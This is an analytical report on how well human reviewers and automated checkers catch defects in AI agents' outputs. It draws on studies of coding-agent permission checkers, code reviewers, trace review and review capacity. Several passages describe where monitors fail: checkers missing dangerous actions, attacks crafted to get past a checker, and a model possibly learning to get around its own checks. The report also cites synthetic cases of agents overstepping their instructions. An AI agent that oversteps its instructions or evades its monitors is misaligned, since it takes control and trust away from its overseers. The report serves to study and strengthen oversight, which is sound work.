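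Testing the human's accuracy wouldn't reveal that they were copying the checker's verdicts. The checker is just as accurate, so the human flags 90% of defects and 5% of good outputs however many verdicts they copy. The overseer has to look at the cases the checker got wrong, for instance by planting defects that the checker is known to pass.

In this example, the human disagrees with the checker only after judging the output, so a disagreement is as informative as it would be from an independent reviewer. An overseer should therefore take it seriously. Agreement is less informative because the human can agree without judging the output, so even a long run of agreement may mean very little.

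Having reviewers record their own verdict before they see the AI's, as *DOCUEVAL* does, prevents this copying, but it also stops the AI from directing their attention to a problem they would have missed. One compromise is to let reviewers revise their verdict after seeing the AI's and to keep both versions, so that the overseer can still compare two separate judgements. Even then, the first verdict is independent only if the reviewer works from the original material. A person who judges a contract from the AI's summary can't notice a clause that the summary leaves out.

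## How accurate human and automated reviewers are

The ordinary reviewer in the running example catches 90% of defects. In published tests, people approving an AI agent's commands caught about 14% of dangerous ones, while some automated checkers caught about 90%. These rates depend heavily on which defects a test contains and how rare they are.

### People and a checker judging the same commands

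In August 2026, Anthropic published a study that compared people with Claude Code's automated checker. A research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid professional testers in a workspace built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

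The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the checker blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed the same. Anthropic reports the totals and the number of commands that only one of the two blocked, and the rest of the table follows from these.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
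|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the testers and the checker would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the checker alone. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the checker allowed. They caught six, perhaps because the less obviously dangerous commands were harder for both to catch.

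With the base rate and losses from the running example, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of defects saves at most 0.27 per output. That is less than the 0.50 a review costs, so this reviewer wouldn't be worth paying even if they never raised a false alarm.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it used the results to justify making the checker the default. The testers worked in an artificial workspace and had less to lose than developers whose own files are at risk, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the checker blocked harmless commands in this study, even though a checker that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

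Anthropic also had a language model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. This agrees with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Users with manual approval also didn't necessarily see every command, since by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt.

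### How much automated checkers catch

Claude Code's checker works in two stages. The first decides quickly and blocks uncertain cases. The second reasons step by step about the actions the first would block, and allows some of them. Anthropic measured both stages in March 2026.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
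| Overstepping actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage therefore removes most of the false alarms but increases the number of dangerous actions missed. If the checker in the running example had the same error rates, the second stage would let through 21 more defects, losing about 2,100, and prevent 794 false alarms, saving about 7,900. It would cause a net loss only if a missed defect lost more than about 38 times as much as a false alarm.

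A ratio that high is plausible for an AI agent. According to Anthropic, a false alarm usually leads to one retry, while a wrongly deleted database may be gone for good. But dangerous actions are probably much rarer than 2%. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, a miss would have to be about 780 times as harmful as a false alarm.

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic considers the checker a clear improvement for people who would otherwise let every command run, but arguably worse for people who review each command carefully. The August study doesn't contradict this,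 because its testers weren't told to look for danger, and careful reviewers might do much better.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Permission Gate* that Claude Code's auto mode had an 81% miss rate on deliberately ambiguous cases. They say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures because the workloads differ. Across all these tests, sensitivity has ranged from 19% to 94% for successive versions of one product, so a sensitivity figure means little without a description of the defects used to measure it.

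Some tests hardly measure the checker because the attacks rarely succeed even without it. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to try to hijack its models with malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. None of 720 attempts succeeded with the checker on, but even with the checker off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or less than once in 720 attempts. A pilot with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, was more informative because it used attacks designed to get past the checker. After Anthropic gave the checker more information about its surroundings, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

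OpenAI has a similar checker for its coding agent, Codex. The agent normally works in a restricted area called a sandbox, and the checker decides whether the agent may act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the checker approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. They treat this figure as a measure of convenience. They tested safety separately, on synthetic cases in which the agent oversteps its instructions, and the checker blocked 90.3% of them.

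The checker rejected the other 0.9% of real requests, all of which users had approved. This would be its false-alarm rate if the users had been right every time. But the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so users' approvals are a poor substitute for trusted labels, and some of the checker's rejections may have been correct.

Researchers can disagree about which actions a checker should block. Trębacz and colleagues report a sensitivity of 99.3% for three kinds of hijacking attack, but 90.2% when they include others, such as deleting or tampering with data. They say that the checker allowed most of the additional cases because these weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

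### Checking an agent's finished work

A person who comes back after an agent has finished a task usually gets an answer and a *trace*, a record of the agent's steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people use these traces to find mistakes. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that can operate a web browser.

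In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and checked the results with the agent's ordinary trace of text and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and several had doubts about what the agent was doing but didn't check. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

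The second study tested three shorter displays on finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can carry out a step badly even when its plan is sensible, and a flowchart shows the plan more clearly than the execution. But the study used different tasks for each display, which may explain some of the difference.

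For the third study, the researchers built a display that links each checklist item to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the ordinary one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

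| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display didn't help people recognise more of the wrong answers. They recognised wrong answers faster, but were also more confident when they missed one. An overseer who rechecked only the verdicts that reviewers felt unsure about would therefore have missed more mistakes with the new display. With only 12 participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the evidence for the rise in confidence is only slightly stronger.

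These participants may have been more careful than people are in everyday work. They could search the web freely. Many also redid parts of the task, which several said they wouldn't do for something unimportant. They also saw far more mistakes than most reviewers do, since half the answers were wrong.

### Why people miss rare defects

People searching for something miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, and psychologists now call it the *low-prevalence effect*. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate in one artificial baggage-screening task quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

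Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers mixed into their routine work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancers were common. The effect also applies to each kind of target separately. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports on a game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a code reviewer who reliably catches common bugs may miss an unusual security hole.

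When targets are rare, people miss more of them mainly because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one, not because they become worse at telling targets from harmless objects. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe this as a consistent finding in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, and note that false alarms usually fall as misses rise.

In the running example, suppose the ordinary reviewer mentally scores each output for how suspicious it looks and flags those above a threshold. Suppose also that the scores of good and defective outputs follow normal distributions with the same spread, but defective outputs score higher on average. If the reviewer raises the threshold until they catch only 65% of defects instead of 90%, their false-alarm rate falls from 5% to about 0.55%. Each flag is then much stronger evidence of a defect, because the ratio of sensitivity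 to false-alarm rate rises from 18 to about 118.

A higher threshold can therefore make sense when defects are rare. At a base rate of 0.5%, the ordinary reviewer's flags are not worth acting on. Acting on the stricter reviewer's flags saves 0.27 per output before the cost of reviewing, which is about the most any threshold could save. But if a missed defect costs 1,000 instead of 100, the ordinary reviewer saves 4.0 per output and the stricter one only 3.2. Reviewers who raise their threshold out of habit may do so even when a miss would be disastrous.

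Inattention is another possible cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, based on a study of 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. A reviewer who passes some outputs without looking catches fewer defects and raises fewer false alarms in the same proportion, so the remaining flags are no more reliable than before.

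Feedback can strengthen or reverse the shift in threshold. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which only people who were told how accurate they had been became less willing to flag targets when these were rare. One explanation is that a long run of correct "nothing here" verdicts teaches people to expect nothing. In a mammography task, feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them flag more. This suggests overseers should be careful about telling reviewers only how often they were right.

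Other remedies for missing rare targets have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments that tested several, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. The only one that improved detection was inserting short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback. It also increased false alarms, as one would expect if it mainly lowered people's threshold for reporting a target.

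Nearly all of this research is about searching images, so it may not fully apply to reading code or commands. The decline in Anthropic's study looks similar, since testers who had seen 50 prompts before the dangerous one had little reason to expect danger. But tiredness or a habit of clicking "approve" could also explain it.

### Why people defer to a machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error: following wrong advice despite evidence against it, and failing to act because the system didn't prompt the person to. A reviewer of AI outputs might accept a wrong answer because the AI system gave it, or overlook a defect because an automated checker didn't flag it.

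Even experts can defer heavily to wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Because the researchers made up the suggestions and built trust in them first, the result shows how much people can defer to a system they trust, not how often this happens in hospitals.

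That experiment doesn't show whether people would have deferred as much to another person. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* tests this. Education experts corrected deliberately wrong scores for student work, labelled at random as coming from a human or an AI system. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the score was labelled as AI-generated. The label made no detectable difference when the score was too lenient. Reviewers may therefore defer more to some kinds of AI mistake than others, so an overseer should test them on both harsh and lenient errors.

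*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of research on AI in medicine, reports that people also defer more when an answer is hard to check. Explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. This fits the Microsoft studies, where a clearer display made people more confident in answers they had wrongly accepted. A direct warning may work better. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings made participants less likely to adopt an AI system's bias, though they were non-experts doing a simulated medical task.

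*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial that also suggests doctors don't copy AI text wholesale in practice. The researchers compared the notes of specialists whose patients had used the chatbot with those of specialists whose patients hadn't, and could hardly tell them apart. But the comparison doesn't show how often the doctors caught the chatbot's mistakes, which an overseer of a reviewer needs to know.

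### What developers think of an automated code reviewer

OpenAI uses an automated reviewer to check code changes and comment on possible bugs. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reviewer checks every change proposed inside the company and, as of October 2025, more than 100,000 changes a day from outside. Developers change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments inside OpenAI, and over 80% of their reactions to comments are positive.

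These figures show that developers find the comments useful, but they don't measure the reviewer's accuracy. The 52.7% is at best a rough guide to precision, because developers may ignore a correct comment or make an unnecessary change. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) describes several comments on her own code that she first thought were wrong but found to be right after investigating for an hour. Even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade comments found it hard to judge them on code that wasn't theirs.

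Reactions to comments also contain no information about the bugs the reviewer missed, because a missed bug produces no comment. Trębacz and colleagues tested how many known bugs the reviewer could find, using problems that an earlier version had found and people had confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the serious ones even with little computing time. But a bug that neither the earlier version nor anyone else had noticed couldn't appear in the test, so the result probably overestimates the share of all bugs that the reviewer finds.

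OpenAI deliberately accepted more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to have a high value of

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a correct comment gains 100 units of value, checking any comment loses 0.5, and a false alarm loses another 10. A comment is then worth making if it has at least about a 9.5% chance of being right. Most developers would probably not tolerate a reviewer that used this threshold. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people bypass noisy tools, so a false alarm also makes developers more likely to miss bugs that the reviewer would have caught later. That is a good reason to raise the threshold, but how far depends on how quickly developers lose patience, which their figures don't measure.

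The reviewer and the AI system that writes the code are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. Developers act on 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written code. In the test on known bugs, the reviewer also found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues still conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. How often developers act on comments can't establish this, since it leaves out missed bugs, and the test on known bugs suggests that the reviewer may be somewhat worse at checking its own model's work.

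Developers may also trust the reviewer too much. Trębacz says that people at OpenAI have started to rely on it and may assume that code it approves is safe to use. OpenAI tracks how often bugs still get through and says that fewer changes now need fixing later. This is better evidence that the reviewer helps than positive reactions are, though other improvements in how OpenAI writes and tests code could have contributed.

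### Why an approval rate can't show sensitivity

The approval rate is 1 minus the flag rate, so it depends on the base rate and the false-alarm rate as well as sensitivity. Very different reviewers can have the same approval rate. For example, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. If 1% of the commands were dangerous, any of the following reviewers would also approve 97%.

| Dangerous commands blocked | Harmless commands blocked |
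|---:|---:|
| 100% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 2.5% |
| 14% | 2.9% |
| 0% | 3.0% |

An approval rate limits the share of defects reviewers can catch only when there are more defects than flags. If 10% of commands were dangerous, users who blocked 3% of all commands could catch at most 30% of the dangerous ones.

Changes in the approval rate are just as ambiguous. Anthropic reported a rate of 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August. Users may have become less careful, or the assistant may have proposed fewer bad commands. The 39% rejection rate for plans also doesn't show how many bad plans users catch, since users can reject a sound plan because they changed their minds.

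### Measuring a reviewer with planted faults

An overseer can measure a reviewer's sensitivity by planting known faults. The overseer takes outputs that experts have confirmed to be good, inserts one fault into each, and mixes them unmarked into the reviewer's ordinary work. The share of planted faults that the reviewer flags estimates *t*. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends also adding matched outputs without faults, and the share of these that the reviewer flags estimates *f*. Both estimates are necessary because a reviewer who flagged everything would catch every planted fault.

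The overseer has to make sure that a planted fault does no damage if the reviewer misses it. Anthropic did this by changing only the text that its testers saw. With code, the overseer can plant faults in copies that nobody will run.

In a test with planted faults, a flag should count only if it identifies the planted fault. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), an OpenAI paper on models that criticise code, contractors inserted bugs into code and rated whether each critique caught a specified bug and, separately, whether it contained trivial complaints or bugs that didn't exist. A long critique that mentions many possible problems is more likely to include the right one, so a high catch rate can come from length rather than skill.

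Small tests give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's sensitivity, the share of faults they catch. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted faults, the 95% interval for their sensitivity runs from about 70% to 97%. If they catch 90 of 100, it runs from about 83% to 94%. The overseer should also spread the faults over time, because people's performance can change during a session. In Anthropic's study, testers' sensitivity fell from about 17% on the first few prompts to 5%, so a test using only those early prompts would have overestimated their later sensitivity.

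Planting too many faults can change the result. Adding 200 faulty outputs to the 10,000 in the running example would nearly double the share of defects, from 2% to 3.9%. If reviewers become more alert when defects are common, they would do better in the test than in ordinary work. Planting a few faults over a long period reduces this problem but takes longer to give a precise estimate.

Planted faults may also be easier to notice than the ones an AI system makes by itself. A programmer who deliberately breaks a calculation may leave an obvious mistake, while the AI system's own errors tend to look plausible. To check for this, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes the ratio

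miss rate on the AI system's own faults / miss rate on independently planted faults.

A ratio of 1 means the reviewer is equally good at finding both kinds of fault. If the reviewer misses 10% of the planted faults but 30% of the system's own, the ratio is 3, and testing with planted faults alone would greatly overstate the reviewer's accuracy.

The ratio would be especially useful for OpenAI's code reviewer, which checks code written by the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues say they have no clean, direct way to measure whether the model learns to get around its own checks. To calculate the ratio, OpenAI would need to find the model's faults without relying on the reviewer, for example by having experts examine a random sample of the code the reviewer passed.

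## When there are more outputs than reviewers can check

Reviewers can check every output properly only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of outputs in a period, *L* is the time one proper review takes, and *C* is the reviewer time available in that period. The inequality comes from *Flow-by-Flow*, which treats it as the condition for substantive review. If a review takes three minutes, the 10,000 outputs in the running example need 500 hours, or about a month's full-time work for three people.

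Beyond that limit, reviewers have to leave some outputs unchecked or spend less time on each. Suppose they have only 250 hours. Checking a random half of the outputs properly is worth 4,050, half as much as checking them all properly. If reviewers instead checked every output in half the time, they would raise false alarms among all the good outputs rather than half of them, so they would have to catch more defects than they would by checking half properly to be equally useful. If their false-alarm rate stays at 5%, the faster check is better as long as it catches more than 57% of defects.

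Reviewers may make more mistakes when they have less time for each output. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of patent examiners, who get less time for each application after a promotion. Once promoted, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

An overseer who counts only the defects caught can easily fail to notice that reviewers have fallen behind. If the AI system produces 30,000 outputs but reviewers can still check only 10,000, they catch about 180 defects, as before, while the number that gets through rises from 20 to 420.

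### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked each developer to use AI tools to double their number of completed code changes within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 code changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

The developers reached the target after ten months. The company also had more active developers by then, so the total number of changes was 3.1 times as high as in early 2025. The number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, which left each reviewer with about twice as many changes. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so the load per reviewer may well have more than doubled.

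| Share of code changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

At these rates, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many changes as before, but about nine times as many changes received no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read some of those changes carefully before approving them, but with twice as much to read, they probably read less closely.

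People didn't get faster at commenting on changes either. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of changes with a human comment took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Company-wide waiting times recovered because more changes went through without a human comment.

### What the steady revert rate means

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, often because it broke something. The share of changes that were reverts fell slightly while human review declined. He and colleagues also found that in the week after completing a change the company had labelled as AI-written, developers made a bug fix 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes, and added a new feature 4.8 points more often. They were busier in general, and the difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance.

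The company may have lost little if the automated reviewer caught the defects that people no longer looked for. If human reviews catch half of all defects, the automated reviewer would need to catch only about 23% to make up for the fall in human coverage. If human reviews catch 90%, it would need to catch about 66%. These figures assume that the two kinds of reviewer make independent errors and that the remaining human reviews are as thorough as before. The drop in comments makes the second assumption doubtful.

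The other reading is that most of the loss does not show up in reverts. Developers revert a change only if someone notices the fault and thinks reverting is the best remedy. They may patch the fault instead, or discover only much later that the code is hard to maintain. Suppose that 2% of changes are defective, that human reviews catch 90% of defects and that the automated reviewer catches none. The fall in human coverage would then nearly double the share of changes with an undetected defect, from 0.40% to 0.78%. But if developers revert only one in ten of those changes, the revert rate would rise by 0.04 percentage points.

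The increase in bug fixes gives some support to the second reading. He and colleagues estimate that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied each developer's bug fixes by 2.6, compared with 1.8 for changes of all kinds. They can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. AI tools also write clearer titles for changes, which makes fixes easier to identify and may exaggerate the increase.

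He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but they don't rule out a smaller loss. There were about three times as many changes, so even an unchanged defect rate would mean about three times as many defects. Experts could learn more about whether quality fell by examining a random sample of the changes that no person reviewed. The company gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, so firms that adopt them more slowly may put less strain on their reviewers.

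### Review in open-source AI projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) measured human review in 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. It treated 42 accounts separately because each had completed at least 300 changes in a single quarter. The first two columns of the table count every change equally, and the last gives more weight to repositories with a larger number of regular contributors.

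| Share of completed changes with a human review | Early 2024 | June 2026 | June 2026, weighted by contributors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No trace of AI tools | 77% | 79% | 78% |
| Traces of AI tools | none found | 71% | 78% |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 44% |

AI-written changes seem to get less review, but the gap disappears in the last column, so it reflects differences between repositories more than differences in how reviewers treat AI-written code. The fall for high-volume accounts also depends on which repositories are included. In repositories active throughout the study, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026. Bodkin and colleagues identified the accounts by volume alone, so some may not use AI. The first row includes AI-written changes that left no trace of AI use.

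The share of all changes with a human review fell from 76% to 68%, according to the monthly counts. Most of the fall came from a shift towards AI-assisted changes and high-volume accounts, which had lower review rates. The review rate hardly moved for changes with no trace of AI.

Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code. On changes with no trace of AI, comments per thousand lines fell from 4.0 to 1.8. Much of this drop occurred because the changes grew by about two-thirds. Comments per reviewed change fell only from about 1.4 to 1.1. Reviewers may have looked at each line less closely, or the extra lines may have needed less comment.

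### Does capacity have to run out?

*Flow-by-Flow* argues that adding reviewers can't keep up with AI indefinitely. Suppose that the reviewing load, *V* × *L*, grows by a fraction *g* each year, while capacity grows each year by a fixed fraction *a* of its starting level. If capacity is *s* times the load at the start, reviewers reach their limit after *t* years, where

(1 + *g*)ᵗ = *s*(1 + *at*).

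The load on the left side compounds, while the capacity on the right side grows linearly, so the load eventually exceeds capacity. The table assumes that reviewers start with twice the time they need and that the load grows by 30% a year. Capacity stays constant except in rows that list a change to it.

| Change | Years until load exceeds capacity |
|---|---:|
| None | 2.6 |
| Capacity grows each year by 15% of its starting level | 4.7 |
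| Load grows by 15% a year instead of 30% | 5.0 |
| Capacity doubles at the start | 5.3 |
| Capacity also grows by 30% a year, compounded | never |

Doubling review capacity therefore adds about 2.6 years before outputs exceed what reviewers can check. If capacity is otherwise constant, this gain is the same however much time was left at the start. Halving the growth rate of outputs nearly doubles the remaining time, so it helps more when more time remains.

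*Flow-by-Flow* describes its inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis, and its conclusion depends on the growth rates being accurate. There is good evidence of sudden surges. The number of changes at the company that He and colleagues studied tripled in little more than a year, and patent applications in Japan rose 2.7-fold between November and December 2025. But a surge when people adopt a new tool doesn't show that output will keep compounding for decades. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that researchers who started using language models had a one-time increase in output of 24% to 89%.

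The time per review could also change. *Flow-by-Flow* suggests that reviews will probably take longer, partly because reviewers can't tell where a text came from, but gives no direct measurements. Better tools might make reviews faster. In the Microsoft study of displays for checking an agent's work, people recognised wrong answers about 15% faster with the new display. If a tool cut all review time by that much, it would offset about seven months of growth at 30% a year.

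The model is also meant for institutions such as patent offices and courts, where anyone can submit work and the institution can't easily refuse it. A company that runs its own coding agents, by contrast, can ask them for less work. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes that these institutions set a fixed number of hours for review and make it slower to submit large volumes. Work would then wait in a visible queue instead of passing with a careless review. In simulations with assumed growth rates, the proposal delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone, but most of that advantage depended on submitters not quickly learning to evade the rules.

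### Can AI check AI?

The prediction that review capacity will run out depends most on the premise that automated reviewers can't replace human ones. If they could, capacity would grow with computing power and might keep pace with the load. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that an automated reviewer makes mistakes, so someone has to verify its verdicts. If another AI system does this, someone has to verify that system too. As long as a person is accountable for the result, the chain must end with a human reviewer whose time is limited.

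The chain of review has to end with people, but they don't need to check every verdict. They can measure the automated reviewer's error rates on a sample with trusted labels. The sample size needed for a given precision is almost the same for 10,000 outputs as for ten million. Even if they repeat the measurement whenever the system or the reviewer changes, they do far less work than if they checked everything.

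Sampling also has limits, because it shows how often the automated reviewer is wrong but not which of the unsampled verdicts are wrong. At a constant error rate, the number of missed defects grows with the number of outputs. People who learn what kinds of defects the reviewer overlooks can exploit that weakness between measurements. And if the law entitles each patent applicant to a decision that a person has actually considered, measuring an average error rate doesn't meet that requirement. *Flow-by-Flow* is therefore more convincing where someone must answer for each decision than where an overseer only has to keep total losses low.

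Automated review also saves people time only if they then read less. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Developers who used AI for review didn't report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. The most overloaded developers may be the most likely to try AI, so this doesn't prove it was useless. But a developer who reads the whole change as well as the AI's comments has more to read than before. The strategies that developers found most useful included making authors check more before they submit and directing reviewers' attention to what matters most.

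### Choosing what to review

Suppose people have time to review only 670 of the 10,000 outputs in the running example. If they choose outputs at random and catch 90% of the defects in that sample, they catch about 12 of the 200 defects. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to screen outputs, though it is the simplest way to estimate the defect rate.

Reviewing the riskiest outputs first catches more defects. Suppose that a fifth of the outputs contain 60% of the defects, perhaps because those outputs are code changes that affect payments. The defect rate is 6% in this group and 1% in the rest. People who reviewed 670 outputs from the risky group would catch about 36 defects.

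Even an overseer with enough reviewers to check everything may do better by concentrating on the risky outputs. Having the ordinary reviewer check all 2,000 of them is worth 8,860, compared with 8,100 for checking all 10,000 outputs. Reviewing the other 8,000 loses 760 because the false alarms and the effort of reviewing outweigh the benefit of catching their defects. The ranking should also account for the size of the possible loss, since a rare defect that deletes a customer's data may deserve more attention than a common spelling mistake.

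Outputs chosen for their risk give a misleading picture of the whole system. In this example, an overseer who looked only at the risky group would conclude that 6% of outputs are defective, three times the true rate. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which AI researchers must explain their work to show that they understand it. To avoid a similar distortion, auditors would choose some projects at random and others because of warning signs, and report the two sets of results separately.

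### Using an automated first pass

An automated checker can choose which outputs people review. Suppose it is as accurate as the ordinary reviewer, so it flags 670 outputs. A person then reviews only those 670 and confirms 90% of the real defects and 10% of the false alarms.

| | Defective | Good |
|---|---:|---:|
| All outputs | 200 | 9,800 |
| Flagged by the checker | 180 | 490 |
| Confirmed by the person | 162 | 49 |

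The person catches 162 defects in their 670 reviews, more than four times as many as in the same number of reviews in the risky group. About 77% of the outputs the overseer blocks are now defective, compared with 27% if the overseer blocked everything the checker flagged. These results assume the person's errors are independent of the checker's.

If the automated checks cost almost nothing, the two stages together are worth 15,375, compared with 13,100 for blocking all 670 flagged outputs without human review. The human reviewer wrongly clears 18 defective outputs, which loses 1,800, but correctly clears 441 good ones, which saves 4,410. The reviews cost 335. If a missed defect cost more than about 226 instead of 100, the overseer should skip the human review and block everything the checker flags.

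The first pass reduces the number of human reviews by 93%. In the model from *Flow-by-Flow*, with a load that grows by 30% a year, a permanent reduction of that size offsets about ten years of growth, compared with 2.6 for doubling the number of reviewers. Reviewers are also more likely to stay alert, because more than a quarter of the outputs they see are defective instead of one in 50, though their attention may still fade over a long session.

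But nobody looks at the 9,330 outputs the checker passed, which contain the other 20 defects. The company that He and colleagues studied had begun to approve some changes automatically after an AI review, so no person checked those changes either. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and keeping track of the code that people no longer read.

Reviewing a random sample of the outputs the checker passed can show whether it is missing more defects than it should. The review itself usually catches very few defects. A sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average, and even a perfect reviewer would need to check about 1,900 outputs to have a 99% chance of finding any. But if the checker began missing half of all defects because the AI system was making a new kind of mistake, a reviewer who catches 90% of defects would have about a 94% chance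 of finding at least one in the sample of 300.

Each defect in that sample represents about 31 among all the passed outputs. If the person finds none, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 104 defects got past the checker. That is a loose limit, but without the sample the overseer would have no current evidence about what the checker misses. The sample takes 150 extra reviews and can also reveal a kind of defect that nobody had thought to look for.

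## Methods that help a weaker reviewer judge a stronger system

Choosing which outputs to review makes better use of reviewers' time, but it doesn't make their judgments more accurate. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let a weaker or busier overseer judge the work of a more capable or more productive system, usually with help from other AI models.

Some researchers worry about outputs that no human could judge, however long they looked. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, warn that even a knowledgeable judge may not be able to tell the truth from a lie too sophisticated for the judge to reason through. Other researchers worry more about outputs that a human could judge, but only by taking too long. A security expert might need two days to find a hidden weakness in a code change. A company can give one change that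 much time, but not 1,000 changes a week.

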